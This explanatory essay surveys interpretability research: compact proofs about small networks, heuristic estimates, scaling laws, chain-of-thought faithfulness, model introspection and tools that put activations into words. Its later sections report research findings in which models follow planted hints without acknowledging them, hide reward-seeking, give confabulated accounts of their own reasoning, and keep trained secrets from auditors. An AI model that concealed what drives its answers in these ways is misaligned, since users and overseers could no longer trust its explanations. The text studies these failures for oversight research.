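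Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on 128 networks. If the account is right, reversing the signs for one of the two shuffles should stop the values from cancelling, and doing so cut accuracy from 99.99% to 0%. Reversing both should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also replaced the step that turns negative sums into zero with one that drops the minus sign. On their account this should make each neuron a better test, and the loss fell.

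Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but neither had shown how the neurons work together. One of the matrix representations for five cards moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space just as the shuffle moves the cards. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, and a complete set has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. This explains both why the neurons respond to a card's position and why matrices fit their values.

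It also explains why networks learn some matrix representations much more often than others of the same size, which the matrix account had left open. The four-dimensional representation with five points needs 5² = 25 neurons, while another four-dimensional one needs at least ten points and therefore 10² = 100 neurons. The networks more often learn the one that needs fewer neurons.

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew could not work the way Stander's group had described, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have shown that the account was wrong, but the original results supported it less strongly than they had seemed to.

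### Proofs that use the mechanism

Wu and colleagues judged the competing accounts using compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The method aims to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to avoid running the network on most inputs, so it needs some fact about the mechanism that covers many of them at once.

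In the version that Wu and colleagues used, a computer program does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. It calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the runner-up in the idealised network.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is too large for those differences to overturn.

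For example, the formula for addition modulo 7 gives the right answer a score of 2 and the runner-up 0.40. The scores depend only on a + b − c, so one calculation covers all 49 pairs. Suppose the program can show that every score from the real network is within 0.7 of the formula's. The right answer then scores at least 1.3 and every other answer at most 1.1, so the network is always right. If the program could only show that the scores were within 0.9, the proof would fail, even if the network never made a mistake.

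The program does not rely on the explanation being true. A false explanation produces an idealised network that differs a lot from the real one, so the proof guarantees little or nothing. This gives two measures of an explanation: how much it shortens the proof, and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. A proof that uses this mechanism can compare the attention different numbers get instead of running the network on every list. But it has to use a worst-case bound for whatever it leaves out to save time, so its guarantee is usually weaker. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed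 more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations closer to the mechanism gave better guarantees.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles of five cards and compared three proofs:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Stander and colleagues' account | 0% | not given |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

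The average for their own account combines guarantees close to 100% for about half of the networks with guarantees of zero for the rest. When they examined the second group, they found that many of these networks did not have the structure they had described. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The failed proofs revealed a gap in their account that neither of the earlier accounts would have exposed, since every network had the features those accounts described.

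Wu and colleagues' result shows that Stander's account is incomplete, but a guarantee of zero does not show that an explanation is false. They point out that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that they may have been too pessimistic about the parts Stander left open.

The main obstacle for larger networks is that small errors accumulate, a problem Gross and colleagues identified in their own proofs. Suppose 400 parts of a network each shift a score by up to 0.01 in ways the explanation leaves out. A proof has to allow for all the shifts going in the same direction, which would total 4, more than enough to erase a lead of 1.60. If the directions were random, the total would usually be only about 0.2. The explanation might then be good enough for almost any purpose except a proof.

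### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, has proposed replacing such proofs with heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without guaranteeing it. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out a principle called the presumption of independence, which allows someone to treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians already do this when they estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2. Their estimates agree well with computer counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

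For the 400 small shifts, a heuristic argument would give an estimate of about 0.2 instead of a limit of 4. If many of the shifts turned out to depend on the same input, the argument would have to include this, and the estimate would rise. In the loan network, treating A and B as independent would be a mistake, because debt affects both. An explanation of this kind consists largely of the relationships that affect the estimate.

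The disadvantage of a heuristic estimate is that it can be wrong without any warning. A correlation that nobody noticed can overturn an estimate of 95% accuracy, but not a proof of it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed conditions that a good general method of estimation should meet, but did not have a method that met them.

One reason to want such a method is to estimate the risk of rare failures. If a model does something harmful on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate such probabilities in small language models. Some methods searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced. Others extrapolated from the pattern of activations on ordinary inputs. Both kinds did better than random testing. The searches, which are a more efficient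 form of testing, did better on this task than the extrapolation methods, which are closer to a heuristic explanation.

The Center has also turned to smaller networks. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its researchers could fully explain only the smallest, so it offered the networks as a challenge.

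### Theories of what training produces

The formula for addition describes the finished network but doesn't explain why training produced it. A mathematical theory of learning would predict the result of training from the data, the network's design and the training method.

For modular addition, such theories exist. Wu and colleagues cite Depen Morwani and colleagues, who studied networks with one layer of neurons that square their inputs. They assumed that training finds the solution with the largest lead for the right answer, relative to the size of the parameters, and proved that this solution must use the cosines and sines that other researchers had found by inspection. Simple networks without attention also tend to use every available frequency, as the theory predicts. For p = 7, using all three frequencies widens the lead from 1.60 to 3.5. However, transformers use far fewer of the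 available frequencies, such as five of 56 in Nanda's, so the theory does not apply to them unchanged.

In the 2025 paper *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Daniel Kunin, Giovanni Luca Marchetti and colleagues also predicted the course of training. In their account, neurons that start with very small parameters become active one group at a time, and the error drops sharply each time. For networks with squaring neurons that learn modular addition, the theory predicts the order in which the networks learn the frequencies and when each drop occurs. These predictions match experiments.

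More general theories have been harder to establish. Buijsman's example is the information bottleneck theory, in which a network first stores a lot of information about its inputs and then discards what it doesn't need for its predictions. This would explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new inputs. But in 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the discarding phase depended on the function used in the neurons. Networks with a common function that turns negative values into zero often showed no such phase and still did well on new inputs.

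Some mathematical results do apply to very large models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The formula gives about 1.99 for a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and about 1.94 for one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes similar computing power to train. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed the larger one. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the formula's constants did not fit the data well and published corrected ones, but the general form has held up.

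Like Kepler's laws of planetary motion, this formula came from fitting measurements, not from a theory that explains them. Greg Yang and colleagues instead worked out mathematically how training behaves as a network's layers become infinitely wide, and used this theory to predict how the training settings should change with size. In 2022 they tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than a published model of the same size.

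These results are useful to anyone who trains a model, but they concern its average error. Two lenders' networks could have the same average error and still disagree about an applicant, and neither formula would help her find out why.

### What has carried over to larger models

No one has given a complete mathematical description of a large language model like the one for modular addition, though some of the same structure seems to appear in these larger models. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied addition in three language models with between six and eight billion parameters. They found that the models arrange numbers along a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line, and proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied arithmetic in similar models in 2024, but they described a collection of rules of thumb,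 with neurons that respond to particular patterns in the numbers. The two accounts may prove compatible, as the accounts of card shuffling did, but showing how those were related took a new analysis and a set of proofs.

Small networks also have advantages that larger ones lack. Stander and colleagues could run their networks on every possible input and draw on a well-developed branch of mathematics, and they still found the work difficult. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. Testing them all is impossible, so any proof would have to rely on the mechanism, and small errors would accumulate over many layers.

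A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network is supposed to do. Modular addition allows one because the right answer to every question is known in advance. Nobody can write a formula for an honest or helpful reply, so a proof about a language model would have to concern something narrower, such as whether it can output a particular password.

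## Do a language model's own words explain what it does?

A language model can explain its answers in fluent English without the sentence templates that MYCIN needed. It can also define a term or rephrase a step on request, as Moore and Paris wanted expert systems to do. But MYCIN built its replies from a record of the rules it had run. A language model writes its explanation one token at a time, as it writes everything else, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

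### People's reports about their own choices

Psychologists have found that people, too, can give fluent but wrong reasons for what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers asked 52 passers-by, who thought they were taking part in a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers asked directly.

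Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the process that leads to such a judgement but rely on general beliefs about what usually causes what, so their reports are right only when the real cause is also plausible. In another of the studies, readers wrongly reported that a certain passage had made a story more moving. People who had read the story without that passage predicted much the same effect, which suggests that both groups drew on the same general beliefs.

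Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show people could never report such causes accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the study have misidentified what introspection is about. The shoppers may, for example, have known which pair looked best to them and been wrong only about what made it look best. But someone who asks why they chose that pair wants to know what made it look best.

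### How Claude added 36 and 59

The clearest example of a false explanation from a language model involves a simple sum. It comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model gets from one prompt to one output. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and its arrows show how the features affect one another. Researchers compute the graph from a more interpretable imitation of the model, then test it by intervening on the original model.

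When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two main paths. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the paths gave 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Claude's reply was a confabulation, a fluent but false statement offered as an explanation. The reply was still a good justification, because anyone can use the method it described to check that 95 is right.

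Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped its circuits for addition directly. If so, Claude's reply resembles the shoppers' reasons, since both give the usual explanation instead of the actual cause.

The evidence for the last-digit path includes an intervention. Claude also used this path to complete a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if those features determine the last digit.

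Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The addition case therefore shows that a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be false, but not how often it is.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

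Claude explained the sum only after answering. Many newer models write a chain of thought before answering. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can help produce the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features inside the model that matched those steps. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence of any calculation.

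*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem of this kind, in which the prompt suggested that the answer was 4 and the model worked backwards from that hint. Dividing 4 by 5 gives 0.8, so the model wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine and then "derived" the answer 4.

It takes a few hours to understand the circuits a model uses on a prompt of only tens of words, so most researchers test chains of thought without looking inside the model. They add something to the prompt that should influence the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

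In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Like the shoppers, the models did not mention position, and they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

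Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or included in data attached to the question. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so readers can't take a long and detailed explanation as a sign that nothing is missing.

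*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint to test 12 models whose parameters are public. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Rates also varied by kind of hint, and the models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

By one measure, the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only about 28.6% of the time in the answers that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the answer gets a less complete explanation.

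These percentages are rough, because they depend on a judgement about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Models also draw on information a user never typed into the conversation, such as old emails. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt contained evidence of the user's politics or other preferences. When an answer followed those preferences, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it.

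All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as a search of the user's emails, than when the same words appeared in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between tool results and user messages. This test is more realistic than a planted exam answer, and an unmentioned influence matters more here because the user may believe the advice is impartial.

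Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) report the newest replication of the hint experiments in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They asked 11 models graduate-level science questions and placed a wrong answer in data attached to each question. They used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly, so that a model would not follow the hint merely because it could not answer the question.

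All 11 models chose the planted answer more often with the hint than without it, and often didn't mention the hint. GPT-5.5 was the least open. It chose the planted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. For two other models the difference was only 3 points. So the problem that Turpin found in 2023 persists, but its size varies greatly between models.

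### When an answer depends on written steps

Barez and colleagues argue from such results that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if each step affects the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, the text includes all the critical causes, and the reasoning is sound.

The hint experiments show failures of the second and third requirements. Models also correct their own mistakes without saying so. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It may write that the third side is 16, but then add 5, 12 and 13 to get the correct answer, 30. Using 16 would give 33, so the text leaves out whatever corrected the mistake.

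The soundness requirement seems out of place. MYCIN's trace would have been faithful even if a typing error had made one of its rules medically wrong. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason badly and that soundness is therefore not a strict requirement, but they later call all four requirements necessary. The other three are enough for their argument.

They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a claim about safety relied on the chain of thought being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. That sample is small, but in medicine a doctor might act on a false reason.

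Scott Emmons and colleagues made the main counterargument in 2025. They distinguished a chain of thought that rationalises an answer the model has already reached from one the model needs in order to reach it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token. If a task requires more, the model has to write down intermediate results, where a reader can see them.

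Emmons and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot and colleagues on their 11 models, by making the hints harder to use. A hint might give the wrong answer as (X + D) mod 4 instead of stating it directly. With letters numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, which add up to 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the planted answer is C.

With these harder hints, most models rarely chose the planted answer without showing the calculation. They did so about as often as they chose that answer with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints, but almost always showed the calculation. GPT-5.5, which had hidden its use of the simple hints most often, chose the planted answer without showing the calculation only 5 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint.

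The experiment supports Emmons's argument, but it doesn't show that the models were unable to hide the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues point out that a model might ignore a hard hint because it can't work out the hint, or because having to reason about the hint makes it less inclined to follow it. They also tried other kinds of calculation, and the models usually showed their working even when they could have found the answer without it, though models trained differently might not show it.

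Dhoot and colleagues used simple hints to compare public versions of OLMo-3, one of the 11 models, from several stages of training. After an early stage, the model often stated that the planted answer conflicted with its own, then openly switched to the planted one. After the next stage, it followed fewer hints but concealed a larger share of the hints it followed, about 57% compared with 43%. It often wrote a new argument for the planted answer and presented it as its own. This is only one model, but the result suggests that training that makes a model harder to mislead can also make it less open.

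How much a model needs to write out its steps also depends on how capable it is. In the tests with large multiplications, most models did much better when they could write out their steps, but doing so improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. If other models also come to benefit less from writing out their steps, those steps will reveal less about how they reach their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku could already add 36 and 59 without writing anything, which is why its explanation could differ from its method.

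Emmons's argument is less useful to a refused loan applicant than its success with hard hints might suggest. A language model assessing her application could mark her down for her postcode without writing out any steps. Such a bias is more like one of the simple hints, which models often followed without mentioning them. The argument is more useful for detecting a complicated plan, such as an attempt to deceive the model's operators over many steps.

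The two sides disagree less than the title of Barez and colleagues' paper suggests. The paper recommends that people keep using chains of thought for communication and for monitoring, in which a person or another program reads the text to detect particular behaviour. A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it leaves out some causes of the answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

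*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows why evidence about a chain of thought's faithfulness can't replace evidence about its monitorability, or vice versa. The researchers asked a model to find security flaws in computer code, then had three other models judge its analyses. The judges saw the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer. They put 42% of the analyses in the right category (correct, partially correct or incorrect), while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

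In one case, the model claimed that certain characters in a piece of text could make a program write past the end of its memory. All three judges accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions in the code stop reading at the first such character. The judges had enough information to find the mistake, so their failure was one of reading and is not evidence about whether the chain of thought was faithful.

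In a second study, Li and colleagues gave models hints that appealed to authority. A monitor with access to the chain of thought correctly identified which answers had changed because of the hint. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the chain of thought helped.

### Whether models can observe their own states

A model might give better explanations if it could observe its own activations, as people seem to observe their own thoughts. In 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues trained language models to describe their own computations, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. The trained models had some success on new questions, and a model generally explained itself better than a different model did. However, this training rewards agreement with those methods, so the model may also learn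 their mistakes.

In another experiment from 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately. The loan applicant would like a similar report of how much her debt counted compared with her income. But the models might have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them without observing how they made any particular choice.

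In 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models could detect changes to their own activations. While a model was running, he added a pattern of activation representing a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The models sometimes detected the change, even though the prompt contained no sign of it.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for calling such a report introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that no one could reproduce from the input alone. It must also come from a representation about those states, such as "something has altered my activations". The second condition is harder to meet. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its internal values exceeded some limit would often be right without representing its own state in this sense.

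They first re-examined experiments by Li Ji-An and colleagues that seemed to meet the first condition. The model received sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". The researchers labelled each sentence according to the model's activations and showed the model some examples. When asked to predict the labels of new sentences, the model was often correct.

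However, the labels were closely related to the meaning of the sentences, so a model could learn to separate kind actions from cruel ones without observing its activations. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activation, unrelated to the meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the model.

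Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem, but he compared only normal runs with runs in which he had changed the model's activations, so "my state is unusual" and "someone has changed my activations" were true in exactly the same cases. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody changed the activations. In this condition, four open-weight models still often reported that someone had changed their activations, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The models seemed to detect that something was odd but couldn't identify the cause.

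Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey used, and that model might have done better. Their second condition may also be stricter than a useful explanation requires. An engineer could rely on a report that changed whenever the relevant activations changed, even if the model did not represent those activations as its own. But the engineer would first have to test whether the report did change with them. Detecting an added concept also does not explain why a model gave an ordinary answer.

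## Can a model's internal states be put into words, and how are the words checked?

Researchers can also use a separate program to describe a model's internal activations in words, instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. They then test the descriptions numerically. The program is usually a language model too, so its descriptions can also be fluent but false.

### Descriptions of single neurons

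In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second run of GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and predicted the activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most descriptions scored far lower.

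A description can score highly and still be wrong in places. Suppose that in a passage of ten tokens, a neuron's activation is 10 at "Paris" and "Rome", 4 at "bridge" and zero everywhere else. The description "capital cities" would lead to predictions of 10 for both cities and 0 for every other token, and would score about 0.95 despite missing "bridge". If the neuron doesn't activate on Oslo or Lima, the score will reflect that only if those cities appear in the passages.

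Jing Huang and colleagues set a stricter test later in 2023, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They first checked whether a neuron responded to everything its description covered and to nothing else. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether the model used it to represent the concept in the description. Even the descriptions that Bills's method rated highest were often wrong about when the neuron responded, and the interventions had little or no effect. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language, which is often vague, is a good medium for such explanations, and whether single neurons are the right thing to describe.

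Many researchers now study features, the patterns of activation used in attribution graphs, instead of single neurons. But a feature can also match its description without having much effect on the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". He found 15 features that responded strongly to particular names. With all 15 switched off, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the sentences. The model may have had other ways to keep track of the names, which nobody could have learned from the descriptions.

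### Oracles that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A researcher runs the model under study on some text, saves its activations, and adds them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in a new prompt. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

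In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. The oracles learned to answer questions about the instructions a model had been following, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the saved activations. The researchers could check every answer because they had the original text.

An auditor usually wants to know something that is not in the text, so Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. But on one of the three kinds of secret tested, the best method that did not look inside the model did better than the oracle. That method had the model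 continue a sentence that began with words like "The secret is".

An oracle that is often wrong can still be useful if people can tell which answers to trust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used the secret-word game to compare ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. They asked four oracles 6,000 questions each. The last three rows of the table give the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

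| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in free text | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Right answers when choosing from 20 listed words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Confidence as a number the oracle writes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Confidence as agreement among 20 answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Confidence as the probability of the chosen word on the list | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

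The confidence score an oracle writes is not a useful measure of how likely its answer is to be right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, though it was right in only 22% of cases. Repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agree works much better. When the Qwen3.6-27B oracle read a model that was hiding the word "blue", it gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. Over 20 attempts, 75% of the answers agreed where it had been right, and only 10% where it had been wrong.

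The oracles were more accurate with a list of possible answers because their free-text answers were often generic words like "secret" or "password". The oracles had extracted more information from the activations than they put into those answers. But someone looking for an unknown goal in a model can't list the possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study in which Arya Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

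*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on the model it will have to read can make the oracle worse. The researchers trained models to each hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each model's activations. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models that hid a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on models that hid the same word did so 35% of the time.

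A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made it more likely to name the word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but never helped with the training questions. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one eight-billion-parameter model and five words, and the effect was smaller for models trained to refuse to reveal the secret. Still, an auditor who gets no answer from an oracle can't conclude that the model contains no hidden information.

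### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracles learn from questions that researchers can already answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced those answers with a numerical test that can be applied to any activation. Their natural language autoencoder works as follows:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers save its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
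2. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model, receives this activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's layers up to the same point, reads only the description and computes a new activation.
4. The training program measures the squared error between the two activations, and adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce it.

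To judge the result, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always gave the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose two loan applicants each earn £60,000 and have no missed payments, but one owes £30,000 and the other owes £50,000. The verbaliser describes the first applicant's activations in the loan network's two nodes as "low debt" and the second's as "high debt", and the reconstructor turns these words back into numbers.

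| Debt | Activations (A, B) | Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | (3, 1) | low debt | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| £50,000 | (1, 3) | high debt | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |

The mean activation is (2, 2), and each applicant's squared distance from it is 1² + 1² = 2. The fraction explained is therefore 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

The verbaliser needed initial training because a language model does not normally receive its own middle-layer activations as input tokens, and an untrained copy wrote nonsense when given them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This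 initial training gave a fraction explained of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training, in which the verbaliser wrote its own descriptions and got a higher reward for a smaller error, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can separately test a description by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

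The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results, and added it to the model's activation at that one point. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

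This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description, the verse did not change, possibly because the plan is spread over several tokens or has its main effect in a different layer. Adding a pattern for "mouse" may also simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

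A second experiment avoids that last problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation as before, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not contain the answer, so this is better evidence that the model was using what the description reported. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and seemed to be absent from the public version.

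Descriptions have also led researchers to causes they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

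### Why a good score does not make the sentences true

In training, a description counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, even if the description is false. In the loan example, the verbaliser could write "homeowner" instead of "low debt" and "tenant" instead of "high debt". If the reconstructor learned to turn these words into the same numbers, the fraction explained would still be 0.75. The descriptions might seem plausible, since tenants in the lender's records tend to carry more debt, but they would be false because the network has no input for housing.

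The words need not make sense either. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while the fraction explained kept rising. To check the later autoencoders for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The fraction explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to have relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against a code, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false sentence can also keep its meaning when translated.

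The descriptions do contain false sentences. The one for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt, yet editing that description changed the rhyme. To study such confabulations, the researchers ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check each claim against the text. They found that:

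- The verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout the main training.
- Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser was right about the subject but named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention.
- A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.
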